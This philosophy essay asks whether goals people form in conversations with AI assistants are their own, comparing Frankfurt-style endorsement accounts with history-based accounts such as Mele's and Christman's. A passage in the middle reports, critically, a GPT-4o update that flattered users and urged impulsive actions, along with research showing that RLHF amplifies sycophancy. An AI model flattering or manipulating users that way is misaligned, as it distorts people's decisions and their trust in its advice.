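# Whether a goal shaped by AI is a person's own: the tests of endorsement and history

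## What it means for a goal to be a person's own

A person is autonomous, or self-governing, when she acts on desires and values that are her own and has the abilities she needs to run her life by them. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a desire someone's own. The question now has practical importance because people discuss personal decisions with AI systems and sometimes leave the conversation wanting something new.

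Suppose a secondary-school teacher who is tired of her job starts talking to an AI assistant in the evenings. She begins with lesson plans, then talks about how drained she feels, and one night describes the weeks she spent looking after her father in hospital. Six weeks later she decides to retrain as a nurse, which she had never considered before. She has now looked up courses and told her sister, so this is a goal, meaning something she wants and is settled on pursuing. ("Desire" and "preference" cover all wants, including idle ones.) What would make the goal hers?

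The case is plausible. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) list what career move to make next among the questions people ask large language models, the systems behind AI assistants. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people who keep AI companions, describes one participant who left their religion and another whose marriage improved. The study attributes both changes to what the companions wrote, though interviews cannot show whether the changes would have happened without them.

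### Competence, authenticity and the single desire

A region that claims political autonomy denies that outsiders may run its affairs, and a person can make a similar claim about her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out where the comparison fails. If an army dictates which laws a president approves, an observer can tell who is coercing whom because the two are separate parties. But a desire that moves a person in spite of herself is part of her own mind. A theory of autonomy therefore has to explain how such a desire could be foreign to her.

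The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the conditions that philosophers propose into two families. Competence conditions require that a person can reason, reflect and control herself well enough to govern her life, without debilitating illness or systematic self-deception getting in the way. The teacher meets them if she can weigh a lower salary against work she would like better and keep to a decision. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values she acts on are her own.

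Competence and authenticity can each exist without the other. Someone with severe depression may be unable to plan a week, yet her wish to become a nurse may go back to childhood and be fully her own. A clear-headed planner could skillfully pursue an aim that a hypnotist gave her. The teacher's case mostly raises the question of authenticity, since six weeks of conversation need not make anyone worse at reasoning. But such conversations may also affect competence. Cheng and colleagues worry that people who hand over personal judgments to AI will lose practice in making them, though they say they did not measure this risk.

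Philosophers also distinguish global autonomy, which belongs to a whole person, from local autonomy, which concerns one desire, trait or value. The usual example is the addicted smoker, who governs her life in general but has no control over her smoking. John Christman states his conditions for autonomy in the local form, saying when a person is autonomous "relative to some desire D". Mele (1993) quotes and then criticises his theory in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The question about the teacher is also local. If the nursing goal turned out not to be hers, she would still be an autonomous person who can vote, sign a contract and refuse medical treatment.

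The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates basic autonomy, a status that most adults must have on any plausible theory, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. Responsibility, equal political standing and protection against paternalism all depend on the basic status. If only a perfectly self-aware person could pass a test of ownership, the teacher's goal would fail, but so would nearly everyone else's. And even if one of her goals were judged not to be her own, that would not by itself entitle her family, or an AI company, to start deciding for her.

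### Ownership, benefit, truth and freedom

Whether a goal is hers is a separate question from whether it is good for her. She might own the goal completely and be miserable on the wards, or a goal that someone planted in her might suit her better than any she would have found alone. Self-government guarantees neither good opportunities nor right action. Some theories do connect the two questions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) holds that satisfying a preference that an AI system induced is not equivalent to flourishing, which it associates with informed commitments that a person endorses on reflection and can revise. On that view, ownership is part of what makes a life go well, but not all of it, because a person can endorse a plan and be wrong about how it will turn out.

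Ownership also does not require true beliefs, at least on many accounts. Suppose the teacher plans to become a nurse because she thinks that nurses choose their own shifts. Her belief is mistaken, but she reasoned from it to the plan herself. Philosophers who base autonomy on a person's responsiveness to her own reasoning allow that she can govern herself while holding false beliefs of all kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a complication. If she chose nursing to escape being responsible for other people, which is largely what nursing involves, there is a sense in which she never authorised what she is doing. The source of a false belief also matters, because a convenient falsehood told by an assistant is part of the goal's history in a way that an error in an out-of-date brochure is not.

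Freedom here means the ability to act without internal or external constraint and, on some conceptions, with enough resources to make one's desires effective. The teacher may own her goal but lack the money for tuition, or have a funded place but a goal that is not hers. Christman (1991) remarks in *Autonomy and Personal History* that hypnosis and subliminal messages make a person prefer to do something without stopping her from doing anything. Giving her more options would therefore not undo the harm, because the problem lies in the preference she uses to choose among them.

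Christman also explains why ownership matters in its own right. When we judge a person's welfare, integrity or moral status, we presume that her preferences are in some important sense hers. The value of political freedom rests on the same presumption. The teacher's sister relies on it too when she keeps her doubts to herself and says "it's your decision".

### Why influence alone cannot be the problem

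If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a goal, nobody would have any goals of their own. The teacher's goal came from outside, but so did her wish to teach, which perhaps began with a history teacher she admired at fifteen. "No person is self-made," as Christman puts it, and influences on a person's development explain every set of values.

Incompatibilists come close to accepting that conclusion. They hold that we do not govern ourselves if causes beyond our control determine our motives, whatever those causes are. That may be right, but it doesn't help with the teacher's case, because it doesn't distinguish between the assistant, the admired history teacher and the weeks in hospital. She needs a way to tell influences that undermine self-government from those that merely contribute to it.

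Asking for an assistant with no influence would not help either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which draws on work about institutions and the design of choices, argues that systems that structure an interaction are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and over time this affects what people come to want. Even an assistant that only gave the teacher a list of ten careers would have directed her attention to those ten and left out the rest.

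Two tests for sorting the influences on a person's goals dominate the literature. On the endorsement test, a goal is hers if on reflection she approves of wanting it and wants it to move her to act. Harry Frankfurt's version of this test is the best known. On the history test, a goal is hers only if it formed without bypassing her capacity to assess and control what she wants.

The endorsement and history tests can give opposite answers, because a person may wholeheartedly approve of a goal she acquired in a bad way. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a paper about preferences in the age of AI, makes a similar distinction between people's preferences about which preferences to have and their preferences about how preferences are formed. It holds that a preference can satisfy one kind and violate the other. On this view, whether a goal was acquired in a bad way depends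 partly on what the person herself would object to, so the two tests may be less independent than they look.

### What is particular about AI assistants

Parents, priests, novels and careers advisers have all given people new goals. AI assistants differ in that they converse, adapt to each user, and may have been trained partly on people's approval.

Conversation is not suspicious in itself. Unlike a book, an assistant can answer every objection the teacher raises, at any hour, but an exchange of reasons is also the standard example of an influence that goes through someone's judgment. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as ownership of one's judgments about what to do and what is true. It finds only one general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy: philosophical dialogue in the tradition of Socrates. Whether the teacher's evening conversations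 resembled that tradition depends on what the assistant wrote.

Adaptation to one person is newer, at least at this scale. Cheng and colleagues compare language models with older decision aids such as the oracle at Delphi, tarot cards and coin tosses. Those did not adapt to the person consulting them, and the oracle's answers were ambiguous, so she had to interpret them herself. In studies that the paper cites, people's feelings about how a coin landed reflected what they had already wanted. A language model gives a specific and confident answer that is fitted to what the user has told it and often agrees with her. A leaning that the teacher unintentionally revealed in the first week could return to her as advice in the third.

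In rough outline, developers train a model on approval by taking one that has already learned from a large body of text, having it respond to prompts, scoring the responses, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. Part of the score can come from raters, who choose the better of two responses, or from users, who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers usually use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer and can score millions of new responses.

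The teacher's own thumbs-up would be one among many, so the training favours what pleases people in general. The assistant adapts to her in particular through the conversation and any memory it keeps of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can go wrong. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks several changes combined to cause the problem and that user feedback probably amplified it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback is an awkward thing to optimise for in a career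 decision, since the teacher can rate the advice tonight but will only learn what nursing is like in a few years.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study an idealised mathematical version of this training, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They prove that it increases a model's agreement with users' false beliefs exactly when agreement goes with higher reward among the responses the model would have given before training, with large rewards counting disproportionately more. To see how often a related condition holds, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

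On most prompts the reward favoured the correction, but these were quiz questions with known answers, unlike "Should I become a nurse?" It seems likely that models agree with users at least as often when nobody can mark the answer wrong, but the experiment did not test that. Preference data are still in use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes preference data from reinforcement learning in its list of training material, but the list does not show how much weight they carry.

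### What each kind of evidence can address

Philosophers use cases to study what ownership is. They keep the teacher and her goal fixed, change one thing about the conversations, such as whether the assistant concealed a purpose, and consider whether this should change their verdict about ownership. Data cannot replace this step, because researchers need some idea of ownership before they know what to measure. But the method depends on reliable verdicts, and people disagree about strange cases.

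Formal models can be used to work out what follows from a standard, but someone has to choose the standard first. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models wants that change over time and that an AI system can itself change. Such a model can be used to predict how a system designed to satisfy the teacher's wants would affect them, but it cannot be used to decide whether her wants in the first week or the sixth are the ones that count. The paper also discusses a theory by the economist George that puts the endorsement test in economic terms, by appealing to people's second-order preferences, which are their preferences about what to prefer.

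Psychological studies can test how well people do the kind of reflection that the endorsement test relies on. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people how they used AI for personal questions and compared their answers with 140,834 messages from their chat histories. Participants ranked asking the AI to make or approve a decision fourth among their uses, but it came first in the records. The participants regularly used AI for personal matters, so the result does not describe the general public, and misjudging how often one asks for decisions is different from misjudging what one wants. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about taking the teacher's word for how she reached her goal.

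Researchers can test whether an AI assistant changes what people want by randomly assigning them to talk with different assistants, or with none. Any difference in what the groups want afterwards is an effect of the assistant. Such a change in preferences, caused by an AI system's actions, is called an induced preference shift. But the finding is about groups, and people can change their minds because of good reasons as well as pressure, so an experiment bears on the history test only if it also distinguishes how people changed their minds.

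Records of real use come closest to showing the history of one particular goal. The teacher's transcripts would show who mentioned nursing first, whether the assistant raised the night shifts, and what it wrote on the evening she talked about her father. They would not include her phone calls with her sister, and they could not show how the six weeks would have gone without the assistant.

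## Accounts based on reflective endorsement

People have desires about their own desires. The teacher wants to become a nurse, and she may also want that desire to determine what she does, or want to be rid of it. Harry Frankfurt based a theory of free will on this capacity in his 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Gary Watson's collection *Free Will* (1982). The theory became the model for hierarchical accounts of autonomy, on which a desire is autonomous if the person endorses it through higher-order attitudes.

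### Frankfurt's theory of 1971

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette or a nursing degree. People have many of these at once, and they conflict. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the first-order desire that moves her, or would move her, all the way to action. Her will can differ from what she intends. A teacher may fully intend to mark essays this evening but watch television instead, because her desire to watch it is stronger.

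A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to have a desire for the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he couldn't. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order volition when a person wants a particular first-order desire to be his will, meaning the desire that actually moves him to act. For example, a man might want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Unlike the doctor, who can want the craving before he has any desire for the drug, this man must already want to concentrate, because otherwise he would have no such desire to act on.

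Frankfurt thinks that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He calls creatures without them "wantons", a class that includes all nonhuman animals that have desires, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton can reason carefully and skilfully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

Frankfurt then compares three people who have the same physical addiction and all take the drug. The unwilling addict has conflicting desires to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but does not care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. According to Pomona College's course notes on the article,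 Frankfurt denies that the willing addict's will is free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet the addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", since he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

The willing addict matters most for the question of ownership. Chemistry produced his desire and he could not resist it if he tried, but on Frankfurt's theory the desire is his own. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends this result, arguing that both addicts lack control over what they do, but only the willing addict is morally responsible for his behaviour, because only his behaviour expresses who he is. A person can therefore own a desire without being able to control it.

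Under the theory, nursing is the teacher's own goal if she wants her wish to be a nurse to determine what she does. The goal is foreign to her if she keeps opening the application form at midnight while wishing she could be content in the classroom. She might fill in the same form in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by watching her.

Frankfurt later connected this to the idea of a goal in his 2004 lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005). He imagines being struck by a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real and it horrifies him, but on his view it does not give him even a weak reason to fire a gun, because killing his son is not among his goals. A person who has a desire must still decide whether to accept it as a candidate for satisfaction or shut it out, and only a desire he accepts can give him a goal.

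### The regress, and Frankfurt's replies

Suppose the teacher does want her nursing wish to move her. This second-order desire is one more desire that she finds in herself, so the account must explain what makes it hers. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need support too, and the series never ends. If something else makes it hers, the hierarchy has not explained ownership. Watson raised this objection in his 1975 essay "Free Agency" and restates it in his introduction to *Free Will*, where he says that higher-order desires are simply further desires, with no special authority unless the person also identifies with them.

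Frankfurt makes the objection harder to dismiss by allowing that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. It is hard to see why a whim about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves. Watson complains that the theory then only moves wantonness from first-order desires to second-order volitions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes a related difficulty, the ab initio problem. If the series of endorsements stops, it stops at an attitude the person has not endorsed, so her autonomy seems to begin with something over which she was not autonomous.

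Frankfurt had anticipated part of this in 1971. He wrote that nothing except common sense and perhaps fatigue prevents people from forming desires of ever higher orders. But someone can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. Such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Watson thought this was no answer, because stopping at one level does not explain why that level has authority. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

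In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt improves his account by explaining when it is reasonable to stop deliberating. A commitment is decisive when the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. Someone adding up a column of figures can stop checking once she is confident of the total, and this isn't arbitrary, even though she may have made a mistake. Similarly, the teacher can stop asking whether she wants to want to be a nurse once she has no relevant doubts left. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt thinks that such a decision also overcomes an inner division and sets a constraint that guides her later choices.

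Wholeheartedness still seems like one more attitude that might need support, so Frankfurt's "The Faintest Passion" (1992) explains it through satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no active interest in changing her condition with respect to it. Because satisfaction is the absence of a tendency, it needs no higher attitude behind it, and no regress begins. But people can also lack any interest in change because they are worn out or sedated. Frankfurt responds that the lack of interest must come from the person's understanding of how things are with her. That helps, but it again requires her reflection to meet some standard, which the appeal to an absence seemed to avoid.

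Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's attempts solve the infinite regress but argues that they do not give sufficient grounds for personhood. Other critics reject the ideal of an undivided will. Edwina Barvosa-Carter points to people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting traditions and for whom many decisions involve ambivalence, and Marina Oshana makes a similar point about living in a racist society. It would be odd to tell such people that their goals are not their own. The criticism also has force in ordinary cases, since someone can choose nursing over teaching and miss the classroom for years. Frankfurt can accept that nursing is her own goal if "without reservation" means that she has no reservations about acting on the desire. If it means that she has no regret about what she gave up, few people's important goals would count as their own.

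### Values, plans and independence

Watson looked for authority in a different kind of attitude. As Whittingham summarises the view in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Watson distinguishes two systems in a person. Her valuational system contains her long-term ends and principles, and her motivational system contains the desires, of varying strength, that determine what she does. She is unfree when the two diverge, for instance when she neglects a family she values for pleasures she doesn't care about.

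Watson's account avoids the original regress of higher-order desires because, unlike a second-order volition, a judgment that nursing is worth doing is about nursing, not about a desire. But someone can still ask what gives a person's values authority over her, particularly if she absorbed them from her parents and has never liked them much. Whittingham raises this objection to hierarchical accounts in general, arguing that they pick out a privileged part of the self without explaining how it governs the rest. She proposes treating autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on the range of considerations a person brings to a decision. Another difficulty is that people sometimes embrace things they do not judge best. The teacher might think that becoming a head teacher would do more good and still choose nursing, while thinking clearly and not feeling overpowered.

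Laura Ekstrom stays closer to Frankfurt. She gives authority to "preferences", higher-order desires that a person formed in searching for what is good, provided that they cohere with the rest of what the person accepts and prefers. This rules out the capricious volitions that Frankfurt allowed. Marilyn Friedman doubts that any level of desire should have priority over the others, and instead requires that desires of different orders fit together.

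Michael Bratman's account adds plans that extend over time. A decision to retrain commits the teacher to applying by a deadline, saving money and turning down jobs that would get in the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plans might bear on ownership because a person persists through time and plans help make her more than a sequence of mental states, so whether a motive has her support may depend on whether it fits her plans. Bratman also gives a role to policies, which are general intentions, including some about which desires to count as reasons. Someone might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge. Like Frankfurt's volitions, such policies are attitudes about desires, but their authority comes from how they organize a person's life over time rather than from their rank in a hierarchy. A drawback is that a sudden change of heart is at first harder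 to count as the person's own, even if she has good reasons for it.

Frankfurt moved in a comparable direction in his later work. As Whittingham describes it, identification there rests on what a person cares about, and above all on love. Someone who loves her child cannot help being moved by the child's interests, and there are things she cannot bring herself to will. Frankfurt regards these limits as part of her autonomy because they show what she is committed to.

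Gerald Dworkin, who developed a hierarchical account in the 1970s, added a condition that matters for goals formed under someone else's influence. In his early formulation, an autonomous person identifies with her desires and also has procedural independence, which means that other people have not manipulated the reflection that led her to identify with those desires. The condition restricts how she reflects but leaves open what she decides, so even a decision to enter a convent and obey its rules could satisfy it. Philosophers who demand "substantive independence" would disagree, because they require that other people not constrain a person in forming her plans, even if she accepted the constraint voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requirement would reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable.

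By 1988 Dworkin no longer required a person to identify with the desires that moved her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required instead that she be able to ask whether she identifies with her desires or might wish to override them. This turned an account of when a particular desire is someone's own into an account of a capacity she has across her whole life, which is closer to a competence condition. A teacher who can question her nursing goal has this capacity even if she never does so, and whatever answer she would give. The revised account therefore suits questions about paternalism better than the question of whether a single goal is her own.

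### Acknowledging a desire or approving of it

Most of these accounts rely on the word "identify", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that neither of its two ordinary meanings is adequate. In the first, to identify with a desire is to acknowledge, without judgment, that it is part of oneself. But an addict can acknowledge his craving in this sense, and so can someone who knows that her upbringing left her with a compulsive need to please. If acknowledgment were enough, every desire a person admitted to having would count as her own. In the second, to identify with a desire is to approve of it. That seems too demanding, because people disapprove of many traits that are authentically theirs and for which they are fully responsible, such as an ambition they regret.

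Frankfurt's lectures contain a reply, which places identification between the two. He describes it as acceptance, in which a person consents to having a desire and to its influence on her, "whether with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation". The ambitious man has not rejected his ambition or tried to stop it from affecting what he does, so on this view it is his. People are usually identified with what is in their minds without noticing it. The exceptions include obsessive thoughts and reckless impulses that they resist or merely witness.

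The reply works well for the ambitious man but less well for addiction. An unwilling addict who struggles for ten years and then gives up seems to have consented, in weary resignation, to being moved by his craving. It would be strange if exhaustion had made the craving his own. Frankfurt could say that giving up the fight differs from accepting the desire, but an observer, and perhaps the addict himself, would find it hard to tell which had happened. Reflective endorsement, in the sense of approving of a desire as one's own after considering it, is a stricter standard than acceptance. It excludes the exhausted addict's craving, but it also excludes some of the ambitious man's character. The choice of standard matters in the case of the teacher, who might never have approved of her wish to be a nurse but only stopped arguing with it.

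### Recommender systems and unwanted desires

In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown (2026) applies Frankfurt's ideas to recommender systems, the algorithms that select which posts, videos and advertisements a platform shows each user. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions and concentrates on two. A person has volitional alignment when she acts on desires that she reflectively endorses. She has self-understanding when she knows what those desires are, or knows herself well enough to form ones that suit her. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but wants to paint. She lacks volitional alignment while she stays at the firm. She already feels frustrated there, but to find the cause she first has to realise that she does not endorse her wish to please her parents.

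Brown uses "second-order desire" more loosely than Frankfurt did, to mean any desire that a person endorses on reflection. Strictly, the lawyer's desire to paint is first-order, and her wish for that desire to govern her working life is second-order. The looser usage does little harm, but the lawyer fits Watson's account at least as well, because she thinks that good lives belong to people brave enough to defy their parents.

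A typical platform works in stages. It removes material that breaks its rules, narrows perhaps millions of remaining items to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each of them, and then adjusts the order, for example so that one creator does not fill the screen. For the scoring stage Brown quotes a simplified formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. With P for the probability of an event and D for dwell time, the time the user is expected to spend on the item, it is:

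V = P(like) + 3 P(comment) + 10 P(share) + 4 D − 6 P(fake account) − 7 P(low-quality news) − 10 P(clickbait)

Suppose the teacher has applied for her course and opens a video app, meaning to revise anatomy. The app has two videos to rank. The table shows invented predictions. Dwell time is in minutes, and the penalties for fake accounts and low-quality news are zero.

| Term | Weight | Celebrity quarrel: prediction | Contribution | Anatomy lesson: prediction | Contribution |
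|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | | **2.40** | | **1.66** |

The platform ranks the quarrel first, although the teacher is twice as likely to press "like" on the lesson. If she also wishes she did not watch celebrity quarrels, no number in the table changes. The positive terms predict what she will do, the negative terms concern the type of content, and no term represents what she wants to want. A user with the same habits who loves celebrity quarrels would get the same ranking. Like the unwilling and willing addicts, the two users behave the same way but have opposite second-order volitions. If the teacher watches the quarrel, the platform adds this to her history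 and will probably predict a longer dwell time for the next one.

If the platform put the chance that the quarrel was clickbait above about 12 per cent, the clickbait penalty would place the lesson first. But this would match her volitions only by luck, and the penalty would also push the quarrel down for its willing viewer.

Brown attributes the failure to ambiguous evidence. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it and want more. She may have found it eye-catching but have no preference for its kind, or think it a waste of time. She may have hated it, or not been watching at all because her husband had started talking to her. The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers cannot work out people's underlying preferences from their choices alone and need other sources, such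 as introspection and discussion.

This is slightly too strong, as an experiment that Brown himself cites suggests. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without any reward for doing so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Setting a limit is also behaviour, and it is rather good evidence that a person does not want some of her desires to move her. Behaviour can therefore reveal second-order volitions, but the formula counts the wrong behaviour. Engagement ranking also frustrates a user only when what she is prone to watch differs from what she wants to be moved to watch, and the simplified formula does not show how often that happens.

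### How recommendations can help people understand themselves

The same systems can improve self-understanding. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept offering her series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". He also imagines Hao, a man long married to a woman, who knows that he is bisexual but rarely thinks about it. When his feed fills with LGBTQ+ content, he starts to ask what his bisexuality means to him. Recommenders compare a user with others who behave similarly, so her feed can show resemblances that friends and relatives, who know only part of her life, may have missed.

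The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about one's own mind in this way. Doyle argues that algorithms generalise about groups, and that a person who accepts such a generalisation about herself is no longer making up her own mind. Brown replies that this argument covers only pure deference, as when someone concludes that he is angry solely because of a reading on his wristband. House and Hao used their feeds to raise a question and then answered it themselves. This is a good reply for those two, but Doyle's objection still applies to any user who doesn't go on to answer the question for themselves.

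Brown is more concerned that the inference may be false. In his example, Farah, who was raised in a conservative Muslim family and considers herself progressive, notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like one and cuts back contact with her relatives. In fact, the platform chose the content because of the London neighbourhood she lives in. Farah endorses her new aim, but she formed it to overcome a trait she may not have.

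Brown therefore wants recommenders to give specific reasons. "Users like you watched this" would have helped Farah only if it had told her whether "like you" meant similar habits or a similar address. He also wants users to have more control, through surveys, a choice of ranking systems from outside companies, or a recommender they can talk to. Engineers cannot yet explain the most complex systems well, and many users ignore the controls they already have. The two remedies can also conflict. If House had specified all her music in advance, she would probably never have seen the playlist that set her thinking. Brown proposes that the system state the resemblance it has found and ask whether she would like more of the same.

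### What the accounts allow

Brown's reforms would make what people see match the desires they endorse. They would not help a user who had come to endorse the quarrel videos after a year of watching them, because what she sees would already match the desires she endorses. On Frankfurt's theory, she has become a willing viewer, and the videos no longer frustrate any desire she has about what to want.

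Frankfurt accepts this kind of result. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them, and holds that responsibility depends on how a person now defines and manages himself. A man who gave himself a bad habit and now fights it conscientiously is to blame for starting it but, on this view, is not responsible for its persistence. Someone can also take responsibility for a trait he did nothing to produce, by identifying with it.

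Philosophers call this a structural view, meaning that only a person's present attitudes and the relations between them matter, not what caused them. Watson's and Bratman's accounts are also structural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on strict versions, the higher-order attitudes need not be rational or well informed, and the person need not have done anything to bring them about. Dworkin's early account is the exception, since its requirement of procedural independence concerns how the person came to identify with her desires.

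A structural view has the attractive consequence that the outside origin of the teacher's goal does not count against it. If she wants to be moved by the wish to be a nurse, and has no reservation about that, the wish is hers. But it would be just as much hers if the assistant had suggested nursing to keep her talking, or if the assistant had called her a born carer because users reward flattery. Watson raises this difficulty in his 1982 introduction, where he asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might also have effective second-order volitions. He admits in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own account.

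## Accounts based on how a desire was formed

Historical accounts hold that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how it was formed. They reject the view that only her present attitudes matter, which would imply that someone who could rewrite all of them at once could give her a goal that was her own.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known version of the objection comes from Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosophy professor who works almost all the time and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but years of careful thought have led her to care about many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, but ordinary persuasion has failed. He hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann. He then hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same hierarchy of values overnight and erase her competing values, without either woman knowing.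 Beth wakes up wanting to spend the day on philosophy, and when she reflects on this desire, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers.

The two women now have the same desires about work, second-order volitions and judgments about what is worth doing. If only these attitudes matter, then either both women's desires are their own or neither's are. Yet it is natural to say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that the dean imposed Beth's. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs "psychological twins" and thinks they may be the most compelling mind-control examples that philosophers use to argue for historical accounts.

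Requiring more harmony among Beth's attitudes would not help, because conditioning can produce a perfectly integrated set of desires, as Christman points out in a note to *Autonomy and Personal History* that answers theories like Friedman's. Requiring that a desire fit her whole life would not be enough either, because severe conditioning could keep her on the same course for decades, making her whole life coherent even though it was manipulated.

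David Shoemaker looks for the difference in the manipulated person's present abilities and suggests that she cannot critically reflect on the implanted values. Weimer replies that a brainwasher need not remove this ability, since he can make the new values so central to Beth's identity that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom questions them. Frankfurt denies that the twins differ in the way that matters.

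Slower influences raise the same problem as overnight brainwashing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of hierarchical accounts argue that oppression can taint a person's judgments about her desires as much as the desires themselves. A woman may want to stay in the background, and approve of wanting this, because she grew up hearing that ambition is ugly.

### Christman's first account: would she have resisted?

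In 1991 Christman replaced the question of whether a person identifies with a desire with a question about how she took its development. Mele quotes his conditions in full. In slightly plainer words, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to that process, or she would not have resisted it if she had attended to the process.
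2. Her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The self-reflection in the first condition is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The hypothetical half of condition 1 covers many cases, since people rarely watch their desires develop. At fifteen, the teacher probably did not notice her admiration for a history teacher turning into a wish to teach. On Christman's account, the wish meets condition 1 if she would have been pleased or indifferent had she noticed. Condition 2 excludes cases in which she would have let the wish develop only because, say, a drug had made her docile.

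Christman sets a low standard of rationality. The person's beliefs must not be manifestly inconsistent, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers nursing to teaching and teaching to law, she also prefers nursing to law. He does not require objectively good reasons for the desire, because he thinks this would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgments of actual people, and so from the idea of self-government.

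Beth's new devotion to philosophy fails condition 1. She slept through the change, but she would have resisted it if she had watched it happen, because she still had her old values at the time. Ann's devotion presumably passes.

On Christman's account, no process of forming desires is bad in itself. He says he can imagine someone autonomously wanting her choices to be formed by any process that a critic describes as destroying autonomy. For instance, someone might ask a friend to hypnotise her into liking early mornings, and the hypnosis would then express her self-government.

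Christman's account is also meant to stop the regress that troubled Frankfurt. A person does not need a further desire in favour of her desire, only an absence of resistance while she is thinking clearly. But the attitudes she would use to decide whether to resist raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a sect raises a girl to welcome its methods of instruction, and she does not resist as she watches those methods give her a desire to obey. Christman can answer that her upbringing inhibited her reflection, but then he needs a way of recognising inhibiting factors that does not already assume she lacks autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that theories are incomplete if they merely stipulate that certain influences "interfere with" a person's thinking, because they do not explain why those influences threaten self-government and others do not.

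### Christman's revision: would she feel alienated?

Christman revised the theory in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). The new version concerns a person's basic organising values and commitments. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) sets out its five conditions, two of which concern competence. The person must be able to form effective intentions based on the value, and she must have the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.

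The other three conditions are hypothetical. Suppose she reflected on the value at length, in a variety of circumstances, in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it, and without anything distorting her reflection. The value is authentic if she would not then be alienated from it. She is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it cannot have a place in an acceptable story of her life, given the identity that guides her over time. Christman intends the five conditions together to be sufficient for autonomy.

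Christman requires that a person not be alienated from a desire, which is more than acknowledging it but less than fully approving of it. Alienation involves "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it". An ambitious woman who has some regrets about her ambition is not alienated from it, so it remains hers. An addict who loathes his craving is alienated from it, even if he freely admits he has it.

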